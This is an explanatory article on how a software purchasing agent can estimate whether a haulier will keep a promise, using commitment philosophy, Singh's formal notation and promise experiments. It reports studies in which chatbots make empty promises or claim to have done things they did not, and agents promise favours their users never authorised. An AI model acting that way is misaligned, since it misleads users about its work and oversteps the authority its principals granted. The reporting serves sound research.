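# How an artificial agent can predict whether its partners will keep their commitments

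## What it means to expect a commitment to be kept

A commitment is an obligation that arises when one party assures another that it will do something and the other acknowledges the assurance. People often plan around commitments. They work for a month before they are paid, and they lift one end of a heavy table because somebody has agreed to lift the other. Michael, in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment*, counts jobs, money, government and marriage among the institutions that depend partly on this willingness to rely on one another. Artificial agents, meaning programs and robots that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, also make plans that depend on somebody else's promise. People mostly judge by feel how likely the other party is to do what it said, but an artificial agent needs an explicit estimate.

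For a program, expecting a commitment to be kept can simply mean estimating the chance that a partner will do what it promised, and planning by that estimate. This estimate is the keep probability, p. Suppose a shop uses a purchasing agent, a program that orders stock and books transport, and a haulier has promised to collect a load on Friday. The agent can rely on that promise, which means acting in a way that succeeds only if the haulier comes, or it can book a more expensive backup now. The choice depends on p.

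### Commitment in the strict sense

Philosophers usually describe a commitment as a relation among a promiser, a promisee and an action. *The Sense of Commitment* (Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich, 2016) summarises this standard view and calls it commitment in the strict sense. The promiser assures the promisee that she will perform the action, and the promisee acknowledges the assurance. Both steps are common knowledge, which means that each party knows they took place, knows that the other knows, and so on. The promiser then has an obligation to the promisee. In the paper's example, Susie owes it to Jennifer to pick up the children from school because Susie has said she is willing and Jennifer has acknowledged this. The promiser doesn't have to use the word "promise", and a plain "yes" is enough when it is obvious that she is accepting an obligation.

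Taken literally, common knowledge requires an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, which nobody holds. *Perceiving commitments* (Bonalumi, Michael and Heintz, 2021) uses a weaker condition, under which the parties mutually know a fact when it is available in their common ground. For the shop and the haulier, an offer and a confirmation that both have read would normally be enough.

Commitments also differ in who owes what. The haulier's commitment is half of a mutual arrangement that Michael and colleagues would call complementary, because one side collects and the other pays. In a joint commitment, both parties commit to a single shared goal, as when two people agree to dig a hole together.

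On the strict definition, a commitment either exists or does not. This is useful for settling whether the haulier owes the shop a collection, but much less useful for predicting whether the haulier will make it, because a reliable haulier and an unreliable one who send the same confirmation have made the same commitment.

### The wider sense of commitment

People often behave as if committed when nobody has promised anything. Michael and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert in which two factory workers, Polly and Pam, have got into the habit of smoking a cigarette together on the balcony during the afternoon break. One day Pam waits and Polly does not turn up. They had no agreement, yet Polly may well feel that she owes Pam an explanation. That feeling will be stronger after two or three years of shared breaks than after two or three weeks. It will also be stronger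 if Pam has stopped bringing a lighter because Polly always has one, or if Pam has to climb five flights of stairs to reach the balcony.

To cover such cases Michael and colleagues describe a minimal situation with two parties, whom they label ME and YOU. It has two conditions:

- There is an outcome, G, that ME wants, or that ME is pursuing or intends to pursue.
- A contribution by YOU, called X, is crucial to bringing G about.

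When both conditions hold, ME has a sense that YOU is committed to the extent that ME expects X because of those conditions. YOU has a sense of being committed to the extent that her belief that ME expects X motivates her. Either sense can occur without the other. For example, Pam may count on Polly even though Polly feels no commitment, or Polly may reluctantly go to the balcony because she believes Pam expects her, even though Pam would not have noticed her absence.

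This sense of commitment comes in degrees, because expectations and motivations do. It can also arise without anyone intending it. When Carla runs for a lift and Victor is standing next to the button, he may feel bound to hold the door simply because he thinks she expects it. Powell and Michael add in *Feeling committed to a robot* that the feeling does not depend on believing one has an obligation. An engineer may stay late to fix a colleague's computer out of a sense of commitment while denying that she owes him anything.

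Bonalumi and colleagues tested how much an explicit promise matters to people's judgements. In the first of their four studies, 364 adults each read one of three versions of a story online. Ashley wants to fetch Beth at seven for a trip to the seaside, Beth insists on nine, and they part angrily. Later that evening Beth changes her mind and writes that she will be waiting at seven. In one version Ashley replies that she will come at seven, in another she reads the message but doesn't reply, and in the third she never receives it. In all three she sleeps in and arrives at nine. Participants judged Ashley far more harshly when she knew that Beth was counting on her. The mean ranks, with higher ranks meaning harsher judgements, were 233 when she replied, 213 when she read the message without replying, and 110 when she never received it. The difference between the first two was not statistically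 significant.

The silent version is rather close to an ordinary promise, since Ashley had proposed seven o'clock herself a few hours earlier. The participants were also assigning blame rather than predicting whether Ashley would get out of bed. Still, an agent that deals with people should allow for partners who think a commitment exists, whether theirs or the agent's, even when the agent's records contain no formal acceptance.

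### Four forms between humans and robots

Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, carried the idea over to machines. They put aside the objection that robots cannot really commit themselves to anything, and asked who might feel or expect what. Four forms result:

- A human has a sense of being committed to a robot. She takes her pills, say, partly because she believes that her robot nurse expects it.
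- A human has a sense that a robot is committed to her. She expects its contribution and is therefore readier to take a risk that depends on it, for instance in a rescue.
- A robot has a sense of being committed to a human. It is motivated to contribute at least in part because it registers that she expects it to.
- A robot has a sense that a human is committed to it. It expects her to do X because X is crucial to the robot's own goal.

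The purchasing agent is like the robot that expects something of a human, except that it is software and its partner is a haulage firm. Michael and Salice say very little about how to build such an agent. They define the form in two sentences, the second of which suggests that a robot with this expectation could actively draw out a person's sense of commitment. They return to it briefly when discussing mutual supportiveness, the readiness of partners to help each other, and suggest that a robot designed to expect extra help from a person might thereby have a stronger sense that the person is committed. They offer no algorithm, no measure of how strong the expectation should be, and no test of whether it is correct.

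Implementing the definition literally would also be a mistake, because it bases the expectation on the robot's own need. Michael and colleagues conjecture that people work this way by default. They suggest that people represent a goal without marking whose goal it is, and so assume at first that everyone will do what the goal requires. They grant that such expectations often fail, and that children have to learn which cues indicate that help is coming. A purchasing agent with only the default would grow more confident in the haulier the more badly the shop needed the load moved. The agent can use the shop's need to judge what is at stake, but it has to estimate p from evidence about the haulier.

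The nearest thing to an implementation that Michael and Salice mention is Rackham, a robot that guided visitors around a space museum from 2002 to 2005. According to *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues, 2019), Rackham recorded its own commitment when it took on a tour, recorded that the visitor knew of this commitment once it had told them, and recorded the visitor's commitment once they had agreed. It used these records mostly to start the tour and made little use of them during it.

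To fill that gap, Fernandez Castro and colleagues sketched a framework but had not yet implemented it. The robot holds an entry, "Expectation (Human follows)". It asks the visitor to follow and monitors whether they do. If the visitor drops behind, the robot stops and looks back, then goes over to ask whether everything is all right. It does not estimate beforehand how likely the visitor is to follow. A museum guide can manage without such an estimate because it notices a straggler within seconds and can easily recover. The purchasing agent would discover the failure on Friday, with the load still on the loading bay and the chance of an early booking gone.

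Powell and Michael later concentrated on the opposite question of how robots can get people to feel committed to them, stay patient and keep paying attention. How people decide whom to count on is also unsettled, so engineers have no complete human procedure to copy. *The Compass of Commitment* (Kaufmann, Fanghella and Michael, 2025) identifies knowing when and how far to rely on others to persist as one of two challenges of joint action, and reports that the mechanisms behind the sense of commitment remain unclear.

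### Predictions and entitlements

"I expect you to come" can be a forecast or a demand. Fernandez Castro and colleagues call the forecast a descriptive expectation. You expect a friend to order a beer because she always does, and if she orders something else, you may be surprised but hardly bothered. The demand is a normative expectation. You expect a friend to give up his seat on the subway to an older person, and if he doesn't, you feel entitled to reproach him, ask for his reasons or impose a sanction.

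A promise from the haulier immediately gives the shop a normative expectation. If no lorry appears, the shop may ask for an explanation and may blame the haulier if the explanation is poor. The promise doesn't settle how strong the descriptive expectation should be. A haulier that has missed six of its last ten collections owes the shop Friday's collection as fully as a punctual one does, but the agent should predict that it will probably not come. The agent can also have a descriptive expectation without a normative one. If another firm's half-empty lorry passes the shop every Friday and has always stopped when waved down, the agent can be fairly confident that it will stop again, but would have nobody to blame if it did not.

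The keep probability, p, is only a descriptive expectation. Entitlement can affect it only by influencing what the partner does. If the haulier expects a complaint for not turning up, the agent should raise p according to how much this haulier wants to avoid complaints. The agent should not raise p merely because the haulier *ought* to come, since the shop's rights are not in themselves evidence of what the haulier will do.

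### Ability and motivation

A promiser can fail because it cannot do what it promised or because it no longer wants to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on trust, has both in view: to trust people is to rely on them to be competent to do the thing and to be willing to do it. The agent can write the keep probability as a product:

p = (chance that the partner is able) × (chance that it is willing, given that it is able)

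The factors require different evidence. The haulier's fleet and schedule help predict whether it will have a roadworthy lorry and a driver on Friday, while its incentives and character help predict whether it will send them to this shop when another customer might pay more.

Some failures don't fit neatly under either heading. Fernandez Castro and colleagues list three uncertainties that can upset a joint action. One is about motivation. Another is about how to proceed, as when a willing haulier sends a lorry while the shop's gate is locked. The third arises when partners share a goal and a plan without knowing it, so a haulier that is unsure whether the booking still stands may give the slot away. Clear messages can reduce the last two uncertainties, but they change little if the haulier has lost interest in the job.

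People respond differently to a partner's failure depending on whether they attribute it to unwillingness or inability. In the first experiment of *The fruits of our labour*, published in 2022, participants encountered one partner whose timing on a drumming task was close to their own and one whose timing was not. They could then press a space bar to charge batteries for each partner. One group believed that the partners could adapt their timing, and the other believed that they could not. Participants worked harder for the partner who matched them, and this preference was stronger in the group that could attribute a mismatch to unwillingness. Judging by the midpoints of the reported confidence intervals, the difference was about 53 key presses in that group and about 18 in the group that attributed a mismatch to inability.

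The experiment measured participants' own commitment to a partner, not their predictions of what the partner would do next. The distinction still matters for prediction. If a haulier missed a collection because of a broken axle and has since repaired the lorry, there is little reason to expect another miss next month. But a haulier who
missed it to take a better offer might do the same on any Friday when another one comes along.

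### The credibility problem

Suppose the haulier is able to come on Friday, but on Thursday another customer offers it more money to use the same lorry on Friday. Collecting the shop's load was the best use of Friday when the haulier made its promise, but it no longer is. The agent needs another reason to expect the haulier to keep its promise.

Fernandez-Castro and Pacherie (2021), in *Joint actions, commitments and the need to belong*, call this the credibility problem for commitments. Michael and colleagues illustrate it with two people, Sally and Frank. Sally makes a commitment to Frank, which is meant to let him predict what she will do even if her desires or interests change. But if the change removes her motivation, Frank has no reason to expect her to act. If he can foresee this, he has no reason to rely on her in the first place, so the commitment doesn't serve its purpose.

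The argument depends on the premise that having promised makes no difference to what Sally will want when the time comes. If that were true, her promise would give Frank no information in the cases where he needs it, since he hardly needs a promise to predict that she will do what suits her anyway. Every answer to the problem depends on this premise being false in some way. For example, a contract with a heavy fine changes what Sally stands to gain by backing out, and Frank can see that it does.

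Most promises have no such contract behind them, yet people keep many of them. One explanation is that a promise creates an obligation and people act on their obligations. Fernandez-Castro and Pacherie accept that norms may motivate people to some extent but doubt that norms alone can explain why people do as they promised, so they look to further motives such as concern for reputation. The haulier's confirmation should therefore raise the purchasing agent's p only as far as the agent has grounds to think that the contract or the haulier's own motives will still give the haulier reason to collect the load after a better offer arrives.

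### How high p has to be

The shop's payoffs fix how much confidence is enough. They are net amounts of money, and the backup is certain to collect the load.

| | Haulier comes | Haulier does not come |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the promise | 400 | −600 |
| Book the backup now | 100 | 100 |

Relying yields 400 with probability p and −600 with probability 1 − p. Its expected value is therefore

400p − 600(1 − p) = 1000p − 600.

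Booking the backup yields 100 whatever the haulier does. Relying is the better choice when

1000p − 600 > 100, that is, when p > 0.7.

The options are worth the same at p = 0.7. At p = 0.6 the haulier is still more likely than not to come, but relying on it has an expected value of zero, so the shop does better to take the certain 100.

More generally, if g is the gain when the partner performs, l is the size of the loss when it does not, and b is the value of the backup, the threshold is (b + l) / (g + l), which here is 700 / 1000. It rises when the backup improves or the possible loss grows, and falls when a kept promise is worth more. The threshold depends only on the shop's situation, and everything about the haulier enters through p.

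Errors in p therefore cost the agent money only when its estimate and the true chance fall on opposite sides of 0.7. If the true chance is 0.8 and the agent estimates 0.95, it correctly relies on the promise and loses nothing by being overconfident. But if the true chance is 0.65 and the agent estimates 0.75, it relies on a promise worth 50 when it could have had 100.

Even an honest haulier may be unable to keep its commitment. If its only suitable lorry is off the road one Friday in three, p cannot exceed about 0.67, so the agent should book the backup. The calculation assumes that the shop cares only about the average result and that a lorry arriving too late is as bad as no lorry. A shop that would go out of business if it lost 600 would need p to be higher than 0.7.

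## Recording what was promised, by whom and on what conditions

The agent can't estimate the keep probability, p, until it has defined what counts as keeping the promise. "The haulier will come on Friday" is too vague. If a lorry arrives at nine in the evening, or at noon when there is nothing on the loading bay, whether the haulier has kept its promise depends on what the two firms agreed. The same problem arises when the agent estimates p partly from earlier bookings, because a list of Fridays without a lorry includes both promises the haulier broke and bookings the shop cancelled.

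### The parts of a commitment

Researchers who study multiagent systems, in which programs, people or organisations interact without a common controller, have a compact notation for promises. Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, gives each commitment a debtor, a creditor, an antecedent and a consequent:

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The debtor is the promiser and the creditor is the promisee. The consequent is what the debtor undertakes to bring about, and the antecedent is the condition on which it undertakes this. A promise without conditions is one whose antecedent is already true. The haulier's promise might read:

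C(haulier, shop, load on the bay by noon on Friday, load collected by 5 p.m. on Friday)

The agent records the shop's promise to pay in a separate entry, with the shop as debtor and the collection as antecedent. In this notation, p is the chance that the haulier collects the load by five, given that the load is on the bay by noon. It doesn't include the chance that the shop packs in time, so the agent shouldn't hold a late load against the haulier.

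In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) also attached a context to every commitment. The context is the group whose rules apply and which settles disputes between debtor and creditor. On eBay, for example, the context is the marketplace, which can penalise a seller who doesn't ship. If the shop found its haulier through a freight exchange, the agent should record which exchange, because its penalties may give the haulier a reason to come.

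The entry does not describe what the debtor wants or intends. In Singh's example, an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats has a commitment to every ticket holder, although it cannot have the goal of boarding them all. If the definition included intentions, the shop could not establish whether a commitment existed, because it has no access to the haulier's intentions.

The consequent should also be something the creditor can check. Singh gives the example of a merchant who sells cello strings, and asks how anyone would know whether a customer had received the oldest string in stock. "Load collected by 5 p.m." is a good entry because the shop can see whether it has happened, whereas "haulier plans its round carefully" is not.

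Singh departs from the strict sense of commitment by holding that a commitment exists as soon as the debtor declares it, so a merchant's offer binds the merchant before the customer accepts it. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi requires the creditor to accept first, partly because a debtor could otherwise "commit" to harming somebody. The agent can accommodate both views by storing the dates of the offer and the acknowledgement. The haulier and the shop have both confirmed, so the two views lead to the same conclusion about Friday.

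### From creation to discharge

After somebody has made a promise, various events can change its status. *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, by Chopra and Singh (2009), specifies who may perform most of them:

| Event | Who brings it about | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The commitment begins |
| Detach | Whoever makes the antecedent true | The commitment becomes unconditional |
| Discharge | Usually the debtor, by making the consequent true | The debtor has kept the commitment |
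| Cancel | Debtor | The debtor withdraws |
| Release | Creditor | The creditor lets the debtor off |
| Delegate | Debtor | Another party becomes debtor |
| Assign | Creditor | Another party becomes creditor |

Haulage firms often delegate jobs to subcontractors. In the course slides *Service-Oriented Computing* (Singh, 2019), the original debtor remains ultimately responsible after delegating. The shop could therefore still complain to the haulier if a subcontractor failed to come, but the agent would have to base p mainly on the subcontractor's lorries and habits.

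*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* (Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh, 2013) turns these events into rules that a planning program can apply. Suppose the haulier and the shop confirm on Tuesday. The haulier's commitment is now active but conditional. On Friday at ten the shop puts the load on the bay, which detaches the commitment. A lorry collects the load at three, which satisfies the commitment and detaches the shop's promise to pay.

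In another scenario, a second customer offers the haulier more money on Thursday and the haulier cancels. The load is not yet on the bay, so the commitment ends as "terminated" under the rules of Meneguzzi and colleagues. It would also have ended as "terminated" if the shop had released the haulier. If the haulier had cancelled at eleven on Friday instead, the commitment would have ended as "violated".

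This makes behaviour harder to predict, because an agent that counted only violations would miss the Thursday cancellation, even though the haulier dropped the shop for a better price in both cases. One remedy is to choose an antecedent that becomes true earlier, such as the shop's confirmation of the booking, and move the readiness of the load into the consequent. A simpler one is to log every cancellation with its time and the reason given. Singh similarly distinguishes a merchant who cancels because a tsunami has destroyed the factory from one who cancels because he can now charge more. A marketplace might excuse the first and penalise the second.

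### Obligations compared with permitted actions

A designer could instead represent an agreement as a set of permitted actions, as researchers have done for agents playing the board game Diplomacy. Before the agreement, the haulier can collect the shop's load on Friday, carry somebody else's, or leave the lorry in the yard. The agreement rules out everything except collecting the shop's load. A planning program can use this representation directly, because it only has to search the actions that remain.

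The restricted set is harder to use for prediction, because a program that assumes the haulier can choose only permitted actions has in effect set p to 1. That assumption is sound when some mechanism blocks the other actions, as when a payment platform holds the money and won't let either party withdraw it. Singh calls such prevention regimentation and contrasts it with regulation, which leaves agents free to break a commitment but attaches consequences. The haulier's promise is an example of regulation, since it determines which actions would comply but leaves the haulier able to take others.

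A list of permitted actions also omits who owes an action to whom, and therefore who could waive it. The four-part record keeps this information, and the agent can still derive the list from it when it needs one for planning.

### Why no lorry came

Suppose the load is still on the bay on Friday evening, or never reached it. The shop sees the same thing in each of the following cases, but it should change p differently in each.

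| What happened | How the agent can recognise it | What it implies about the haulier |
|---|---|---|
| Broken promise | The condition held and nobody released the haulier, or the haulier cancelled on its own account | May show unwillingness, if the haulier was able to come |
| Release | The shop let the haulier off | Nothing |
| Unmet condition | The load was not on the bay by noon | Nothing |
| Misunderstanding | The two firms' records of the commitment differ | A fault in communication |
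| Promise without means or authority | The haulier had no suitable lorry when it promised, or the person who promised could not bind the firm | Its promises need checking before anyone relies on them |

Only a broken promise bears directly on a partner's motivation, and even then the agent needs to know why it was broken. Singh imagines a trustworthy friend who promises him a lift to the airport but doesn't turn up because he forgot or had an emergency. The friend has still violated the commitment, so the agent should record the cause along with the violation.

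Misunderstandings can occur even when both parties behave correctly. In an example from Chopra and Singh, a bookseller offers Alice a book for $12, and her payment and the bookseller's cancellation cross in transit. Alice concludes that the bookseller owes her the book, since she paid before she heard of any cancellation. The bookseller concludes that the offer had ended before the payment arrived. Each has reasoned correctly from the order in which they saw the messages. A message from the shop that the load is ready could cross a cancellation from the haulier in the same way.

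Chopra and Singh propose that the parties agree beforehand whether a payment or a cancellation takes precedence, and notify each other when a condition comes true. Without such an agreement, the agent has to compare records afterwards. In *Exception diagnosis in multiagent contract executions*, Kafali and Torroni (2012) describe a procedure for contracts with deadlines, which they illustrate with a delivery process. The procedure distinguishes misalignment, where two agents have different views of the same commitment, from misbehaviour, where their views agree but the debtor fails to perform. The purchasing agent should ask for the haulier's version of the commitment before it logs a broken promise.

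Sorting the cases can change the shop's decision. Suppose the haulier's lorry came on six of ten earlier Fridays. The raw rate is 0.6, below the 0.7 the shop needs in order to rely on the promise. The log records a different reason for each of the four misses. The shop released the haulier, the shop failed to pack in time, the firms' messages crossed, and the haulier took a better-paid job. The haulier had no live commitment in the first two cases, so it kept six of eight, a rate of 0.75. If the agent also sets aside the crossed messages, because they are not evidence about willingness, the haulier came on six of the seven Fridays when it knew it was due, or about 0.86. The crossed messages still belong in the estimate of p unless the firms have fixed the problem, since the load stayed on the bay that day too. Ten bookings are very few, but the raw rate would be the wrong starting point even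 with a hundred.

### Promises without the means to keep them

A haulier's promise can become impossible to keep if the lorry breaks down, but some promises are impossible from the start. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies these in chatbots and calls them empty commitments. For example, a chatbot may answer "I'll remind you tomorrow" although its software runs only when the user writes, so no reminder will come. A commitment can be empty because the program has no tool for the action, because it won't be running at the right time, or because another person would have to act and the program can't pass on the request.

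Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests for later action, such as reminders, callbacks and messages to send when an event occurs. They gave these requests to four open-weight language models (models that anyone can download and run) of 8 to 14 billion parameters, and varied the tools available. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9% of responses failed. Of all responses in this condition, 37.2% contained an empty commitment and 8.7% claimed that the program had already done something it had not. With a scheduling tool, the failure rate was 14.8%.

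A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of responses without tools, mostly because it declined or explained how users could get the result themselves. The same model labelled all the responses, including its own, so its score is less reliable than the others. The labelling also tended to overcount failures. After comparing it with human labels, Tang and colleagues estimated that the open-weight failure rate was at least 31.5%. More than half of the requests came from hand-written templates, on which the models failed about twice as often as on commands from a voice-assistant collection. The overall failure rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of requests, although the problem was common in all four small models.

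When the models had no tools, giving them a short paragraph on what they could not do reduced failures from 45.9% to 25.0%. It made no difference when they had a scheduler. Some models promised a reminder but never called the tool that sets one. Tang and colleagues call such a promise unanchored. They found that, with the scheduler, 7.6% of the commitments that needed a tool call were unanchored, excluding replies that were really requests for details from the user.

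If the haulier's booking chatbot tells the purchasing agent that a driver will come on Friday, the agent should check that a real booking backs the promise. It should ask for a booking number and, where it can, look that number up in the haulier's dispatch system. Until then it should record the promise as unconfirmed. An empty promise also differs from one that a model could keep but breaks for gain, because such a breach is evidence about the model's incentives.

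### Promises without authority

A program may promise something feasible that it has no right to promise. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi observed this in *Trilemma* (2026), an experiment in a simulated company chat. Personal agents had to divide two tasks among four employees. Two of them, Alice and Carol, had each privately told colleagues that they didn't want to work with Bob, but one of them had to. They gave their agents broad instructions to handle the staffing without waiting for approval.

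Nine models played the scenario ten times each, with one agent acting for Alice and one for Carol in each run, making 180 agents in total. Of these, 31 offered the other employee favours that no employee had authorised, such as help with a review or a project handover. In one run, Carol's agent promised Alice access to meetings that Carol herself did not attend. Eleven of Claude Opus 5's 20 agents made unauthorised offers, as did nine of Qwen3.8-flash's 20 and none of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The offers helped to persuade the other side in only one run. Taraz and colleagues tested a single scenario, into which they had built a conflict, and do not claim that the rates would hold in other settings.

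Singh's account explains what is wrong with these promises, because it requires a commitment to trace back to something the debtor communicated, either directly or by empowering somebody else to speak. Carol had asked her agent to sort out the staffing, and it is very doubtful that this covered promising her time to others. An agent that recorded Carol as the debtor would be estimating the reliability of a person who had never heard of the promise.

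The record needs separate fields for who made the promise, who is supposed to carry it out, and what evidence shows that the first party could commit the second. If a haulier's agent agrees to a Friday collection at the usual rate, the firm's published booking terms may be enough evidence. If it also offers six months of free storage, the purchasing agent should ask a person at the firm to confirm before relying on the offer.

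### Who may release a promise

Authority also matters when someone is released from a promise. Suppose a warehouse worker at the shop tells the haulier's driver not to come on Friday. This releases the haulier only if the worker is authorised to speak for the shop. Otherwise the haulier still owes the collection, though it may sincerely believe that it doesn't.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested how language models handle cancelled promises in a group chat. An assistant promises a team member (the creditor) to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final. Later somebody cancels. The experiment varied who cancelled and how, whether the assistant had a written policy on cancellations, and how long it had to hold the promise. Six models went through a total of 1,440 scripted episodes, and the reported results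 come from 1,080 of them. The correct rule was that only the creditor, someone the creditor had named, or someone authorised by the operator's policy could release the assistant.

The models either acted on promises that had been cancelled or dropped promises that were still in force. Without the written policy, the small model Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 69% of runs after the creditor had directly cancelled it. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway when the condition came true. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague with no authority to cancel it told it to. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. Some of these runs would have failed anyway, but the two models dropped promises that nobody had cancelled in only 31% and 17% of runs, respectively.

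Wei and colleagues then gave five of the models a ledger for recording each promise and every change to it. Qwen3.5-9B carried out 67% of released promises without the ledger and 6% with it, counting releases both by the creditor and by people the creditor had named. But without a rule about who may release a promise, the models wrote invalid releases into their ledgers in 42% to 85% of runs, and they dropped more promises than before when someone without the right to release them said they could. Combining the ledger with the written policy worked better. The strict accuracy of gpt-6-luna rose from 49% with the policy alone to 83% with both, although the gains for the other four models were smaller and less certain.

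The chats were synthetic and only the creditor answered the assistant's questions, but the results still give fairly specific guidance for the purchasing agent's own log. In a related test, a stored list of open promises and their creditors that did not record releases made some models more likely to carry out promises the creditor had cancelled. So the log should hold each commitment's current status, who changed it, and whether that person had the authority. When a machine partner fails to perform, the agent should also find out whether somebody else told it to stop. A partner that drops a job on a bystander's word is unreliable, but the shop can reduce that risk by agreeing on a single contact who may cancel.

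### Commitments that nobody put into words

A log of explicit promises leaves out expectations like those of the two colleagues who always took their cigarette break together. Singh distinguishes explicit commitments, which at least one party represents, from implicit ones, which consist of habits of interaction. For example, people waiting for a bus are committed to not jumping the queue, though none of them need say so. He adds that the line between the two is fine, because an implicit commitment can become explicit when people discuss it.

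Suppose the haulier has kept Friday afternoons free for the shop for several months without promising to. The agent could log this as an implicit commitment, together with the evidence for it: how often it has happened, and whether the haulier knows that the shop has come to depend on it. It could then give the entry a weight w between 0 and 1:

p = p₀ + w(p₁ − p₀)

Here p₀ is the chance that the haulier would come anyway, out of habit or convenience, and p₁ is the chance that it would come if it had explicitly promised. The weight w is the fraction of a promise's effect that the unspoken expectation has. If p₀ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.9 and w is 0.25, then p is 0.6 and the shop should not rely on the haulier. Relying on it would be the better choice only if w exceeded 0.5.

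Singh gives no numbers for this distinction, so the agent must start with a guess for w and correct it by counting how often such expectations are met. It must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. A long run of Friday visits already raises p₀, and should raise w only if it gives the haulier reason to think that the shop is relying on them. If the partner is easy to reach, the agent can avoid most of this guesswork by asking on Tuesday whether the haulier will come on Friday and logging the answer as an ordinary promise.

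## Why partners keep promises they could profit from breaking

Whether the haulier turns down another customer's better offer on Thursday depends on how much it would gain by dropping the shop and how much that would cost it. The purchasing agent can write this as an inequality. A partner that is able to keep its promise does so if

T ≤ qF + V + R + m

The symbols stand for the following:

- T is the temptation, meaning what the partner would gain by breaking the commitment, before any cost of breaking it. For the haulier, this is the extra profit on the other customer's job.
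- F is the penalty for breaking the commitment, and q is the chance that somebody enforces it. A haulier that expects to escape the penalty half the time will count only half of it.
- V is the value of the future dealings with the promisee that the partner would lose.
- R is the value of the reputation that it would lose with third parties, such as other shops looking for a haulier.
- m is the internal cost of breaking the promise, which the partner would bear even if nobody punished it or found out. In a person this may be guilt, and in a machine a trained disposition to do as it said.

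The partner acts on what it believes these amounts to be, so a penalty clause that the haulier has never read gives it no reason to turn down Thursday's offer.

*Promises and expectations* (Ederer and Stremitzer, 2017) groups people's reasons for honouring an obligation in much the same way. A third party may enforce it (qF), breaking it may reduce later earnings (V and R), or the promise may have moral force of its own (m). The agent can estimate the first two largely from contracts and order books. It has no such documents for m, so researchers have had to study it by experiment.

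The inequality gives a yes or a no, but the agent needs a probability. Rearranging it gives

m ≥ T − (qF + V + R)

The right-hand side is the part of the temptation that the external costs don't cover. The chance that an able haulier is willing is the chance that its m is at least this large. If penalties and lost business outweigh the other customer's offer, the haulier will come even if breaking promises doesn't bother it. If the offer exceeds them by 50, the haulier will come only if breaking its word would feel at least as bad as losing 50.

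### Emotions that work like a contract

A person who breaks a promise may feel guilty or ashamed, and other people may be angry with her. She can foresee this, and so can anyone who relies on her. Michael and colleagues argue that anticipating these emotions works much like a contract, because it makes breaking the promise less attractive. Michael and Salice add that keeping a commitment can feel good, because it supports a person's self-esteem.

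In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank asked how feelings such as guilt could persist when they make people pass up profitable chances to cheat. His answer was that people who feel guilty about cheating also get opportunities that cheats do not, because others prefer partners whom they can see to be honest. This works only if others can recognise an honest disposition and dishonest people find it hard to imitate. Blushing is a useful sign because few people can control it.

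The purchasing agent deals with the haulier through booking messages, and a dishonest firm can write the same messages as an honest one. The agent may benefit from the haulier's sense of guilt, but it can't tell beforehand whether the haulier has any.

This account also leaves open what causes the guilt. The haulier might feel bad about letting down a shop that was counting on it, or about breaking its word. The agent needs to know which, because it can influence each cause in a different way.

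### Guilt at disappointing someone

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, proposed that people feel guilty when they believe they are letting somebody down. They called the desire to avoid this guilt "guilt aversion" and tested it in a game for two players, whom we can call an investor and a worker. If the investor stays out of the project, both receive $5. If she goes in, the worker can take $14 and leave her with nothing, or he can choose "Roll". He then gets $10, and a die decides whether she gets $12 or, if it shows a one, nothing. An investor who ends up with nothing therefore can't tell whether the worker let her down.

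Rolling costs the worker $4, so T is 4. The players met once, anonymously, and faced no penalty for breaking a promise, so qF, V and R are roughly zero. A worker who cared only about money would never roll.

Guilt aversion gives m a formula. Let τ be the probability of rolling that the worker thinks the investor has in mind. Rolling is worth $10 to her on average (12 × 5/6), so he believes that she expects 10τ dollars. If he doesn't roll, she gets nothing and falls short of that expectation by the full 10τ. Charness and Dufwenberg assume that his guilt is proportional to the shortfall:

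m = γ × 10τ

Here γ measures how sensitive he is to guilt. Suppose a worker has a γ of 0.6. If he thinks the investor puts the chance that he rolls at 0.5, he would feel $3 worth of guilt for not rolling, so he takes the $14. If he thinks she puts it at 0.8, the guilt would be worth $4.80, so he rolls. On this account, a promise works by raising τ.

Without messages, 44% of workers rolled, compared with 67% when they could first send the investor a written message. In a version where staying out paid $7 each, messages raised the rate from 25% to 49%. Across both versions, 79% of workers who promised to roll did so, while 33% of those who sent no promise rolled. This gap overstates the effect of promising, because workers chose whether to promise, and those who meant to roll anyway may have been more willing to promise.

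Charness and Dufwenberg also asked workers to guess what investors had expected. In the $5 version with messages, workers who rolled guessed on average that investors had expected 73% of workers to roll, while workers who didn't roll guessed 45%. This fits guilt aversion, but it would also appear if workers first decided what to do and then assumed that investors had expected it.

Another of their results fits the theory poorly. When investors wrote to workers instead, only 39% of workers rolled, slightly fewer than with no messages at all. Yet the reported averages imply that workers' guesses about investors' expectations rose from about 46% to about 58%. Believing that investors expected more of them evidently wasn't enough to make these workers more cooperative.

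Workers might also have kept their promises because the experimenters could see their choices. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment under a double-blind procedure designed to remove this influence. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals, so concern about what the experimenters thought is an unlikely explanation.

### Keeping one's word for its own sake

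A promise puts the promiser under an obligation and raises the promisee's expectations. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) pointed out that the earlier experiment could not separate these two effects, and separated them by switching partners after they had talked.

In his experiment, 192 students in Jena played eight rounds, each with a new partner. The two players exchanged short messages, and most promised to roll if they got the chance. The computer then picked one player, the decider, to make the worker's choice from the earlier game, with payoffs in euros. Before the decision, the computer replaced the other player, the recipient, in half of the pairs with a recipient from another pair. The decider knew about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier conversation, but the recipient didn't know about the switch.

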